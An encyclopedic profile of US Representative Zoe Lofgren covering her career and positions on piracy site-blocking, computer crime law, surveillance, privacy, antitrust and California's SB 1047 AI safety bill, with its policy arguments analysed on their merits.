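# Zoe Lofgren: career and record on technology and AI policy

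## Education, early career and posts in Congress

Zoe Lofgren is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from San Jose, California. She won her seat in 1994 and has held it since; the Congress that ends in January 2027 is her sixteenth. Much of her work there has been on technology, first on internet copyright, privacy and surveillance, and more recently on AI. Since January 2023 she has been the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee), which oversees federal civilian research. In 2024 she opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. After Democrats won back the House in November 2026, she said she would seek to chair the committee.

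### Before Congress

Lofgren finished high school in Palo Alto in 1966. According to a biography from her office, she worked the night shift at the Eastman Kodak plant there to save for the college costs that her state scholarship did not cover. She earned a bachelor's degree in political science from Stanford in 1970 and a law degree from Santa Clara University in 1975.

Lofgren began working in politics between her two degrees. Accounts of her early career differ by a year on some dates, but according to the U.S. House of Representatives' historical entry, *LOFGREN, Zoe*, she worked for Congressman Don Edwards from 1970 to 1978. Edwards was a Democrat who represented San Jose and sat on the House Judiciary Committee. Lofgren worked for him in Washington and then in his San Jose office, where she stayed on while she studied law. She was on his staff during the committee's impeachment inquiry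 into President Richard Nixon, and she joined the committee herself two decades later.

After leaving Edwards she turned to immigration law. She was a partner in the firm Webber and Lofgren from 1978 to 1980, according to the Catt Center, an Iowa State University centre on women in politics, and taught the subject at Santa Clara's law school over the same years. She also helped found Community Housing Developers, a San Jose housing nonprofit, and became its first executive director. Her first elected office, in 1979, was a seat on the board of the San Jose Evergreen community college district.

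Lofgren won election to the Santa Clara County Board of Supervisors, the county's five-member governing body, in 1980 and served until 1994. Some biographies count from 1981, presumably because she took her seat that January. Her campaign's *Meet Zoe* describes the board as the county's first with a female majority. She served on the county's traffic authority and chaired a committee that studied extending BART, the Bay Area's regional rail system, into the South Bay. Technology hardly figures in this part of her career, and she came to Congress as an immigration lawyer and county politician who knew about housing, clinics and roads.

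### The 1994 primary

Edwards announced in January 1994 that he would retire at the end of the year, after 32 years in the House. His district, then the 16th, covered half of San Jose and all of Gilroy and Morgan Hill, as the local newspaper La Oferta reported in *February 19, 1994* (1994). Tom McEnery, a former mayor of San Jose, was the favourite to succeed him. Six Democrats were on the ballot.

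Blanca Alvarado, a San Jose councilwoman who had shown interest in running and then withdrawn, endorsed Lofgren in March at a community health centre. She chose the setting because Lofgren supported health care for poor children and their mothers. La Oferta's report, *March 19, 1994* (1994), compared McEnery unfavourably with Lofgren, saying many residents saw him as a spokesperson for the privileged. The paper was hardly neutral, but the passage shows that Lofgren's supporters wanted voters to see the race as a choice between neighbourhood services and downtown buildings.

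Lofgren's campaign says she was 20 points behind at one stage, a figure to treat with some caution because it comes from her own side. She drew attention with a dispute over her ballot description, in which she wanted to be listed as "county supervisor/mother". State law did not allow this, but the California legislature changed the law later that year.

On 7 June 1994 Lofgren won the Democratic primary with 16,168 votes, or 45.3%, which implies a total of roughly 35,700. She beat McEnery by about 1,100 votes, or about three percentage points. Turnout was low, at 32.4% of registered voters in Santa Clara County and 35.1% statewide, according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote, June 7, 1994 Primary Election* (1994).

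That small vote in effect decided who would represent the district, because California's parties then chose their nominees in separate primaries and the 16th was so heavily Democratic that the party's nominee could expect to win in November. Edwards had held the seat, under various district numbers, since its creation in 1963. Lofgren won the general election with 65% of the vote, in a year when Republicans gained control of the House. Through 2024, her general election share never fell below 64%.

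A safe seat lets a member of Congress build up years of service, which count heavily when parties assign committee posts.

### A district that moved south

Lofgren has represented San Jose under three district numbers: the 16th until 2013, the 19th until 2023, and the 18th since then. California redraws its congressional map after each census, and the map first used in the 2022 election changed her constituency considerably. The 18th keeps downtown and eastern San Jose, Morgan Hill and Gilroy. It also extends south through San Benito County into the Salinas Valley, a major vegetable-growing region, and includes Salinas, Watsonville, Hollister and Soledad. About 65% of its residents are Hispanic.

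The usual description of Lofgren as a Silicon Valley congresswoman is only partly right. Many of her constituents work in or near the technology industry, but many others live in farm towns an hour or more from it. Santa Clara County is split among four districts, and Palo Alto, Stanford and Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, are in districts neighbouring hers.

California's congressional districts changed again when voters approved Proposition 50, and in November 2026 voters used the new map to remove five Republican incumbents. That left the state with only four Republicans in Congress, according to *5 races that changed the face of California's congressional delegation* (Miller, 2026). From January 2027, Lofgren's district also includes parts of Fresno and Kings counties, further inland. She chairs the California Democrats' delegation in the House, the largest either party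 has from any state.

### Committee posts

Most of the detailed work of the House happens in committees, and a member's influence depends largely on which ones she sits on and whether her party has the majority. By the House historian's entry, Lofgren's main assignments are these:

| Committee | Member | Leadership post |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | 1995 to present | Chair of its immigration subcommittee, 2007–2011 and 2019–2023 |
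| Science (under two names) | 1995–2005, 2011 to present | Ranking member since January 2023 |
| Ethics (then called Standards of Official Conduct) | 1997–2003, 2009–2011 | Chair, 2009–2011 |
| Homeland Security | 2003–2011, 2013–2015 | None |
| House Administration | 2005–2023 | Chair, 2019–2023; chair of its elections subcommittee, 2007–2011 |

The Ethics Committee investigates the conduct of House members. The House Administration Committee oversees federal elections, campaign finance and the agencies that support Congress, such as the Capitol Police and the Library of Congress. Lofgren chaired House Administration until January 2021, according to her campaign's biography, but according to the historian's entry she served two full Congresses as chair, until January 2023.

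Lofgren has taken part in all four modern presidential impeachment proceedings. She was a staff member during Nixon's and one of the House's prosecutors in Donald Trump's first trial. She also sat on the select committee that investigated the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

Every post as chair in the table falls in 2007–2011 or 2019–2023, the only years since she arrived in which Democrats controlled the House. By January 2027 she will have spent 24 of her 32 years there in the minority. Neither of the full committees she chaired has much authority over technology, so on that subject she has mostly had to persuade other chairs or stop them.

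### What a ranking member can and cannot do

The ranking member is the most senior member of the minority party on a committee and the counterpart of the majority's chair, but has less power than one would expect from the title.

A committee chair decides which subjects get a hearing and which bills get a markup, the meeting at which the committee debates and votes on amendments and decides whether to send the bill to the full House. A bill that never gets a markup usually dies without a vote. The ranking member cannot schedule hearings or markups. She speaks for her party at them, directs its committee staff, invites its witnesses, questions officials and proposes amendments. On the Science Committee she may also sit in on every subcommittee. But Republicans hold the majority, so her amendments need some Republican votes to pass.

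The gap is wider still in getting information from the government. A chair can write to an agency for documents and, if it refuses, use a subpoena, which is legally binding. On the House's main investigative committee, Oversight and Government Reform, the chair need only consult the ranking member first, a requirement that imposes "little meaningful limitation", according to *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates. The Science Committee has its own rules, but under House rules a subpoena requires either a committee vote or a chair to whom the committee has delegated the power, so the minority cannot issue one on its own.

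Lofgren was in the minority and had no subpoena power, but she could write letters. By 19 October 2026 she was demanding that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Energy Secretary Chris Wright answer outstanding oversight requests (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). Neither man was obliged to answer quickly. On 12 November, nine days after the election, she told agencies, companies and individuals connected with the committee's oversight to keep all their records (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight*, 2026). She still could not subpoena those records, but recipients could now expect a Democratic chair in January who would be able to demand them.

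A ranking member can also legislate by finding a partner in the majority. In September 2026 Lofgren introduced a fusion energy bill with Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the Science Committee's research and technology subcommittee, according to her office's *Lofgren and Obernolte Lead Introduction of American Leadership in Fusion Act* (2026). Getting a markup is much harder without a majority sponsor, though a subcommittee chair's sponsorship does not guarantee one.

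### Which committee controls what

House rules give each committee a jurisdiction, the subjects on which it handles bills and oversees agencies. No single committee covers all of technology, and Lofgren sits on two that deal with it in quite different ways.

The Science Committee deals with research and standards. Its jurisdiction includes NASA, the Energy Department's civilian research, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research. It can write legislation that requires NIST to develop a test for AI models, or that pays for computers academics can use to run them. It has much less control over what private companies may do.

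The Judiciary Committee's subjects include copyright and patents, antitrust, criminal law, government surveillance and immigration. It is the starting point for questions such as whether a website is liable for its users' piracy, or when the police may read someone's email. One of Lofgren's subcommittees now has artificial intelligence in its name, alongside courts, intellectual property and the internet, according to Votewiser's *Zoe Lofgren CA Democratic Representative*. She also sits on the antitrust and immigration subcommittees. A third committee, Energy and Commerce, handles consumer protection and telecommunications, and she is not a member of it. A broad AI law could easily need the agreement of all three committees.

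NIST is an agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements, technical standards and voluntary guidance. Its work includes establishing how to measure a length exactly, how to compare the accuracy of two face-recognition programs, and what makes an encryption method sound. In AI, it has published a framework that companies can use to manage risks, and it houses CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models and develops AI standards, which was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. NIST does not license AI models or fine the companies that make them. Its guidance becomes binding only when someone else adopts it, for instance when a legislature writes it into law or a government department puts it into a contract.

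Preemption is the rule by which a federal law overrides or blocks state laws on the same matter. It follows from the Constitution, which ranks federal law above state law. Congress can preempt state law explicitly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state law.

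The effect of a preemption clause depends on how it is written. If Congress required AI developers to report serious accidents within fifteen days, California could still require reports within three days if the federal law set a minimum standard, but not if it set a maximum. Congress could also bar the states from regulating AI without imposing any federal duties, in which case nobody would have to report anything. People who say they favour a single national standard may mean any of these. The choice has practical consequences for a member from California, whose legislature often acts on technology before Congress does.

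### The 2026 election and the Science chair

Lofgren kept her seat in the election of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. K&L Gates counted at least 250 of the 435 House seats for Democrats, a gain of at least 40, and at least 54 seats in the Senate.

She declared for the chair the next morning. "I will be seeking the Chair of the House Science Committee," she said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). Her first stated aim was to end what she called the Trump administration's politicisation of science; AI came further down, with quantum technology and fusion. Ten days later she was already going through the committee's January business, including climate science and the Environmental Protection Agency, in an interview with Curwood and Doering (2026), *A New Top Priority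 for House Democrats?*

Lofgren is the likely choice for Science chair because a ranking member normally moves up when her party takes the majority, but House Democrats appear not to have voted on the post by 5 December. Parties settle most committee leadership informally in the weeks after an election, and the House makes it official when the new Congress meets in January. The House Democrats' Steering and Policy Committee recommends chairs to the party's House members, who then vote. Those members nominated Hakeem Jeffries for speaker in November by 251 votes to 11 (Skinner, Mesa and Miller, *List of Democrats Who Voted Against Hakeem Jeffries for House Speaker*, 2026). He was still naming the steering committee's leaders on 2 December (Office of Debbie Wasserman Schultz, *Speaker-Designate Jeffries Announces Wasserman Schultz as Co-Chair of Steering & Policy Committee*, 2026).

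## Positions on internet freedom, privacy, copyright and antitrust

Lofgren became known for her work on technology policy on the Judiciary Committee, well before there was much AI legislation. In 2011 she was among the main House opponents of a bill to block foreign piracy websites. But since 2025 she has sponsored site-blocking bills of her own, and some of her former allies now oppose her. Her positions on computer crime, surveillance and antitrust have changed much less.

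### Liability for what users do online

Many websites publish whatever their users upload, and some of it infringes copyright. Intermediary liability is the question of when the law holds the website, or another company between the user and the audience, responsible. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) gives such companies a "safe harbour" from damages for their users' infringement. A host qualifies if it takes down infringing material when the copyright owner notifies it and meets some other conditions. It does not have to check uploads in advance. Takedown notices do little about a site whose operators live abroad and ignore them.

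Judiciary chair Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in October 2011. The bill provided two ways to act against such sites. Under the first, the Attorney General would seek a court order against a foreign site that served Americans and whose operator was committing or facilitating criminal infringement. The order would require internet providers to block their subscribers' access to the site, normally within five days. Search engines would have to remove their links to it, and payment and advertising companies would have to stop serving it.

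Providers would probably have blocked sites through the domain name system (DNS). When someone types a site's name, a DNS server looks up the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. To block the site, the provider's server stops giving out that address.

SOPA's second method would have let copyright and trademark owners act without first going to court. An owner could send a notice to a site's payment and advertising companies, which would have five days to cut the site off unless its operator sent a valid counter-notice. This would have applied to American sites too.

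Lofgren set out her objections in a statement printed in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2013). She thought the notice system would undo the DMCA's safe harbour, because a site could lose its income over its users' infringement and could not use the safe harbour as a defence. A "portion" of a site was enough to trigger a notice, so one page could endanger a large website. She also objected that the blocking duty was open-ended, because providers had to take any "technically feasible and reasonable" measures and the bill did not specify whether these included inspecting the contents of users' traffic. She expected blocking to fail because users could type in a site's numerical address directly, which she said any ten-year-old could do.

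Lofgren said she shared the goal of reducing piracy but preferred to cut off the money that keeps criminal sites running. Maria Pallante, who headed the US Copyright Office, replied at the same hearing that many of the worst sites give films away and carry no advertising, so there is no money to cut off. She added that cutting off income is too slow when a site is streaming a live match. Pallante granted that blocking sites was not a small step, but wanted the Attorney General to have the power to do it.

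Lofgren worried more broadly about precedent. In an interview quoted in ProPublica's *SOPA Opera*, she said the government would, for the first time, order internet providers "to enforce a blacklist of banned websites".

eWeek reported that the committee defeated an amendment to remove DNS blocking in December 2011. At the same markup, Lofgren opposed an amendment that she said would protect providers who blocked a whole site when the court had named only part of it. But opposition outside Congress was growing fast, and Smith agreed to drop DNS blocking in January 2012. On 18 January, Wikipedia and thousands of other sites went offline or posted protests. Smith shelved the bill two days later.

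### Her own site-blocking bills

In January 2025 Lofgren introduced the *Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would create a two-step procedure for courts to order providers to block foreign piracy sites.

First, a copyright owner or exclusive licensee asks a federal court for a preliminary order against a site. The petitioner must swear that the petition is accurate and try to notify the site's operator, who has 30 days to contest the claim. If nobody appears for the site, the judge may appoint an expert to check the evidence. For live events, the court can act without hearing from the operator.

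The owner then asks the court to order providers to block the site. The judge can do so only after finding that blocking will not interfere with lawful material on other sites, significantly burden the provider or harm the public interest. The court must publish its orders, with some exceptions for sensitive information. A provider that complies in good faith cannot be sued over the blocking.

| | SOPA (2011) | Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act (2025) |
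|---|---|---|
| Who can seek blocking | The Attorney General | Any copyright owner or exclusive licensee |
| Which sites | Foreign sites serving Americans whose operators commit or facilitate criminal infringement | Foreign sites primarily designed for infringement, marketed for it, or with no other significant commercial use |
| Who must block | Internet providers; search engines must also drop links | Broadband providers with at least 100,000 subscribers and public DNS services with revenue above $100 million |
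| Time to comply | 5 days, unless the court sets another limit | 15 days, or 20 for good cause; at most 7 for live events |
| How long an order lasts | No fixed limit | 12 months, renewable; for live events, until 48 hours afterwards |
| Cutting off payments and advertising | By court order or private notice | None |

Lofgren says in her office's *Rep. Lofgren Introduces Targeted Legislation to Combat Foreign Online Piracy* that she opposed SOPA to protect the open internet and has now found a remedy that affects only the infringers. She worked on it for more than a year with the technology, film and television industries. Her office also cites the more than 40 countries that have adopted site blocking over the past decade.

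The comparison partly supports her. Her bill does not include SOPA's system of private notices to payment companies, which most directly threatened sites hosting users' material, and it does not apply to American sites. But it lets private companies seek blocking, which SOPA reserved for the Attorney General, and they need to show only that infringement is likely, whereas SOPA required criminal conduct.

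Two of her 2011 objections also apply to her own bill. First, it requires "reasonable and technically feasible measures", nearly the phrase she had criticised as open-ended, and forbids courts to prescribe a method. She now presents providers' freedom to choose as a safeguard, because they can pick the least intrusive method. Second, blocking is still easy to evade. The bill bars courts from requiring providers to stop people using virtual private networks (VPNs), which get round most blocks by routing traffic through another computer.

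Her office also describes the bill as narrower than it is. The office says blocking orders would apply only to sites that "exist solely to infringe copyrights", but a site qualifies if infringement is its primary purpose. Courts would check whether an order blocks lawful material on other websites, but not on the targeted site, so an order could block legal content there too.

In September 2026 Lofgren and Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, replaced the bill with the DEFEND IP Act, which merges it with a Senate proposal led by Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Her office's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026) repeats the case for court supervision. Van der Sar's *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* reports that the new version covers more providers, including those with as few as 50,000 subscribers, and gives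 operators 20 days to respond. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who had opposed SOPA alongside Lofgren, introduced a rival bill that also covers VPNs. Under Issa's bill, a site blocked because of a copyright owner's error could receive up to $250,000, according to Van der Sar's *Two U.S. Site-Blocking Bills Compete Over VPN Rules and ISP Liability*. Lofgren's bill lets such a site ask the court to lift the block but provides no compensation.

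The critics include groups that fought SOPA. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, would rather copyright owners sue the operators, and calls blocking an infrastructure for censorship. It also warns that a large DNS service has users worldwide, so an American order could block a site for all of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) points out that many unrelated sites share one numerical address, so blocking that address would block them all. Trendacosta (2026) makes the EFF's case against the latest bill in *Site-Blocking Will Not Defend IP, No Matter the Bill's Name*, and expects bad-faith requests as well as overblocking.

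The best evidence from supporters of site blocking comes from abroad. A witness told a House hearing that traffic to targeted piracy sites fell by 70% in Portugal and by 25% in a year in Australia, according to IPWatchdog's *House IP Subcommittee, Witnesses Urge Action on Site Blocking Mechanism, NO FAKES* (2026). These figures suggest that blocking deters many casual users, but they would overstate the drop in piracy if some of those users moved to sites not yet blocked.

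Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Issa and Tillis are leaving Congress, so Lofgren is the most likely person to bring the idea back.

She has also long supported net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat lawful traffic alike and may not block or slow a site for their own commercial reasons. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015 and repealed them in 2017. In 2018 Lofgren signed a discharge petition to force a House vote on restoring them, but it fell short of the required majority of members. The commission restored the rules in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. Site blocking gives providers a role in policing traffic that many net neutrality supporters would rather they not have, though it does not strictly contradict net neutrality, since the rules never protected unlawful content.

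### Limits on computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Congress never clearly explained what this means. A prosecutor could therefore argue that anyone who obtains information from a website while breaking its terms of use has exceeded authorised access, because the site authorises use only on those terms. Lofgren and Wyden (2013), in *Introducing Aaron's Law, a Desperately Needed Reform*, gave lying about one's age on Facebook and checking personal email on a work computer as examples of what could become a crime. On this reading, the government can jail people for breaking rules that a private company wrote and few users ever read.

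Lofgren and Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, named their bill after Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist. Swartz had used a script to download a huge number of academic articles from the database JSTOR through MIT's network. He faced up to 35 years in prison, according to the government, and took his own life in January 2013 before trial. Lofgren posted drafts of the bill on Reddit and revised them after public comment.

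Aaron's Law would have deleted "exceeds authorized access" from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It would have defined access without authorisation as obtaining information without the right to do so, by knowingly getting round a technological or physical barrier such as a password, encryption or a locked office door. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary of Aaron's Law* from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, this definition would still have covered someone who tricked an employee into revealing a password. The bill would not have changed the separate provision that bans viruses and attacks that knock sites offline.

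The bill would also have repealed a fraud provision that largely duplicated another and accounted for more than a third of the charges against Swartz. It would have limited longer sentences for a second offence to actual repeat offenders. The existing wording arguably allowed prosecutors to seek them against a first-time defendant facing several charges in one case.

Critics said the definition would miss an employee with a valid password who copies customer files for a competitor, because that employee has not bypassed any barrier. Lofgren and Wyden replied that trade secret, copyright, wire fraud and medical privacy laws already cover this. They admitted that some companies wanted to keep the right to sue insiders under the hacking law.

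It is also unclear how much the bill would have helped Swartz. Prosecutors alleged that he changed his computer's identifying details to get past blocks that MIT and JSTOR had put up, and they could have argued that this bypassed a technological barrier. The bill's limits on stacked charges might have helped him more.

The House was already resisting reform in March 2013, according to The Next Web's *Reformation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has run head first* (2013). Lofgren introduced Aaron's Law that June with the Wisconsin Republican Jim Sensenbrenner, but the Judiciary Committee never marked it up. Brian Knappenberger, who made a documentary about Swartz, blamed the software company Oracle, which he said had a financial interest in the existing law. This is an allegation, but it fits the corporate worries that the sponsors described. Lofgren and Wyden reintroduced the bill in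 April 2015, but it stalled again. Techdirt's *Aaron's Law Reintroduced To Try To Reform Dangerous, Broken Anti-Hacking Law* (2015) reported that the Republican senator Rand Paul had joined them as a new sponsor.

The Supreme Court then did part of what Lofgren had wanted. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use. The court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the act. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering files or databases that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive for using permitted ones is not enough. But it did not decide whether only technical barriers can put files off limits or whether a contract can too, so the ruling did not fully settle the terms-of-service question. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges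 over terms of service alone. A later administration can reverse that policy, whereas Aaron's Law would have put the limit in the statute.

### Surveillance and data privacy

Lofgren has worked on two kinds of privacy: limits on what the government may search, and limits on what companies may collect.

Her surveillance amendments concerned Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. When a targeted foreigner and an American write to each other, the agencies get the American's messages too. They can later search the data for that American's name or email address. Critics call this a "backdoor search" because the government would ordinarily need a warrant to read those messages.

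Lofgren and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried to end warrantless searches for Americans' communications through an amendment to the annual defence spending bill. The amendment barred agencies from spending money on such searches, with limited exceptions, and barred the National Security Agency and the CIA from pressing companies to build security weaknesses into their products. A spending amendment suited them because neither controlled a committee, and it could get a vote on the House floor without a Judiciary Committee markup.

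The House passed the amendment with support from both parties, by 293 to 123 in June 2014 and by 255 to 174 in June 2015, but congressional negotiators left it out of the final spending law both times. In June 2016 it failed by 198 to 222, days after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. Intelligence Committee leaders had argued that it would stop agencies from checking whether the gunman had been in contact with terrorists abroad. Supporters answered that the agencies could get a warrant. When the House debated renewing Section 702 in April 2024, a separate warrant amendment, which also had support from both parties, failed on a 212 to 212 tie.

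Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, a Democrat from a neighbouring Silicon Valley district, introduced the Online Privacy Act in 2019, 2021 and 2023. The bill would let people see, correct, delete and move the data companies hold on them, and decide how long companies may keep it. Companies could collect only what they needed and would have to ask for consent in plain language.

The bill would create a Digital Privacy Agency with about 1,600 staff and a director serving a five-year term. At the time, the Federal Trade Commission, which has many other duties, had only about 40 people policing privacy. State attorneys general could also enforce the law. Opponents of a new agency thought it would be simpler to give the commission more staff and powers.

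One section of the bill let people ask for a human to review a decision that could significantly harm them, such as the refusal of a loan, if a company had made it using only software. The bill regulated a use of AI years before Congress took much interest in AI models themselves. It applied to the company making the decision, whatever software the company used.

None of the three versions got a markup. Eshoo's committee, Energy and Commerce, had primary jurisdiction over the bill, and its leaders preferred their own privacy bills. Eshoo left Congress in January 2025.

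### Antitrust and the large platforms

Under antitrust law, the government or a rival must usually prove in each case that a company harmed competition. In June 2021 a bipartisan group on the Judiciary Committee proposed stricter rules for the largest online platforms. The rules would cover companies worth more than $600 billion that had enough American users and were important to other businesses' sales. In practice that meant Google, Apple, Amazon and Facebook, and possibly Microsoft.

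Four of the bills dealt with these platforms. One, by David Cicilline, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the antitrust subcommittee, barred platforms from favouring their own products over those of businesses that depended on them. Another could force a company to sell a business that gave it a conflict of interest, such as running a marketplace and also selling on it, as Amazon does. A third made it harder for platforms to buy competitors. The fourth required platforms to connect with rival services and to let users move their data.

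Lofgren and several other California Democrats opposed the package in committee. Lofgren argued that it was too sweeping for the problems it addressed and could damage a successful American industry. Opponents also warned that the bills could outlaw features consumers like, such as a map at the top of search results, and that connecting a platform to outside services could expose users' data.

The sponsors answered that they had investigated the four companies for 16 months and found that each was a gatekeeper that could set terms for its competitors. Ordinary lawsuits took years, and a smaller rival could be gone before one ended. Cicilline's bill let a company defend a practice that was necessary to protect users' data, if no less discriminatory method would work. Lofgren's side had reason to doubt this defence, since the company would have to prove it.

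The committee approved the bills, passing the divestiture bill by 21 votes to 20. House leaders never brought the four platform bills to the floor, and they expired in January 2023.

In September 2022 the House passed a milder bill by 242 to 184, with Lofgren among the 16 Democrats who voted no. It raised the fees companies pay when they notify the government of very large mergers and lowered them for smaller deals, which brought in more money for antitrust enforcement. It also made it easier for state attorneys general to keep their antitrust cases in the court where they had filed them. That mattered to Google, which Texas and other states were suing at the time. Congress enacted the changes that December as part of a spending law.

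### The charge of closeness to industry

During the 2021 fight, critics suggested that Lofgren was protecting companies she had ties to. Her daughter worked as a corporate lawyer at Google, and the technology industry has been an important source of money for her campaigns. Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so this money comes from their employees and political committees. Eshoo and Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, defended her and called the criticisms "ad hominem attacks".

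Her antitrust record lends some support to her critics. She was one of two Democrats in Congress who opposed the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Google in 2012, and in 2017 she called the European Commission's $2.7 billion fine on the company unfair. She and Google also both opposed SOPA.

The charge explains less of her record on other issues. The Online Privacy Act would have restricted the data collection on which Google and Facebook built their advertising businesses. Aaron's Law worried companies that wanted to sue their own employees, and her site-blocking bill would put new duties on large internet companies at Hollywood's request. Lofgren also represents San Jose, which gives her other reasons to resist breaking up companies that employ many of her constituents. The donations and her daughter's job don't show which reason mattered most to her.

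## The case against California's AI safety bill SB 1047

Lofgren rarely writes to the California legislature about its bills, but on 7 August 2024 she wrote to Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, asking him to set aside his bill SB 1047. Seven other California House Democrats joined her in opposing the bill the following week, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it at the end of September.

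### What the bill required

When Lofgren wrote, the current version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), was the 3 July text. That version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Wiener's office said such a model would be substantially more powerful than any that existed then, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

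The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
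- other harms of comparable severity

Harm from information that people could get elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety plan. The plan had to name tests that would give "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor altered copies of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to add reasonable safeguards before release and could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

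Only state officials could sue under the bill. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later violations up to 30%. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

Wiener amended the bill in August, partly at the suggestion of the AI company Anthropic. The main changes concerned the standard of care, fines and fine-tuning (training an existing model further on additional data).

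| | Text on 7 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Who becomes a developer by fine-tuning a covered model | Anyone who uses at least 3×10^25 operations | The same, but only if the fine-tuning also costs over $10 million |
| What the developer must be able to shut down | Covered models, and any derivatives it controls | Only models and derivatives it controls |
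| When the largest fines apply | Any violation from 2026 | Violations from 2026 that cause harm or an imminent threat |
| Compliance statement | To a new state division, under penalty of perjury | To the Attorney General, with no perjury clause |
| Safety plan | Sent to the new division | Published with redactions |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2028 | From 2026 |

KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This overstates the limit in the bill's final text, which required harm or an imminent threat for the largest fines but not for court orders to stop a violation.

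### Whether the science could support legal duties

Lofgren argued that AI safety science was too immature to support the bill's requirements. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that developers had no standardised evaluations to establish with confidence whether a model could cause critical harm. She also said the bill required firms to follow guidance from NIST and industry that did not yet exist.

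Lofgren was wrong about the guidance. The July text required developers only to "consider" it, and NIST had published a detailed draft on the misuse of such models that month. Wiener pointed to the draft in his reply of 11 August (Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*). He added that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, to do this kind of testing. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear.

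Lofgren had a stronger argument about evaluations. The bill's July text would have required tests "sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance, but nobody could say with much confidence which tests those were. That December, Elizabeth Kelly, director of the federal AI Safety Institute, said it was hard to recommend safeguards "when we don't actually know which ones work and which ones don't", according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024).

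The August amendments addressed much of this objection. Under a reasonable care standard, a court would consider how well a developer had investigated and managed the risks, and how its safety plan compared with those of similar developers. Courts judge doctors and engineers in much the same way, without needing a single agreed test.

Lofgren still opposed the bill. She and Anna Eshoo told the Assembly's speaker on 19 August that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). Some of their evidence was weak. They said in a footnote that statistical analysis had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models, but the paper they cited was about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and did not show that the abilities were unreal.

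The science remains immature in some important ways. Educated Guesswork's *AI Security Policy* (2026) describes a model's behaviour as untrustworthy whenever it handles third-party input, and says current best practice is to assume the model will misbehave and to limit the damage. This supports Lofgren's description of the field more than her conclusion, because a legislature can, for example, require developers to limit what a model can access even if nobody can predict what it will do.

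The International AI Safety Report, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if AI capabilities advanced suddenly.

### Demonstrable and hypothetical risks

Lofgren wrote that SB 1047 focused on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable ones, meaning harms already observed, such as misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental impacts and the displacement of workers. She also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons.

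The complaint about neglect was a fair criticism of the bill, but not of the legislature as a whole. Wiener replied that California usually takes up such proposals one at a time, and listed nine other AI bills on subjects such as deepfakes, election advertising and automated decisions. Newsom went on to sign 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*.

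The dispute over evidence is harder to settle. Wiener said the bill was about pathogens and attacks on power grids or banks, whatever one thought of existential risk. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons capabilities as a potential threat from their models. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, cited a study in which researchers had turned GPT-4 into a system that could do rudimentary website hacking (Gandhi, *Setting the Record Straight*).

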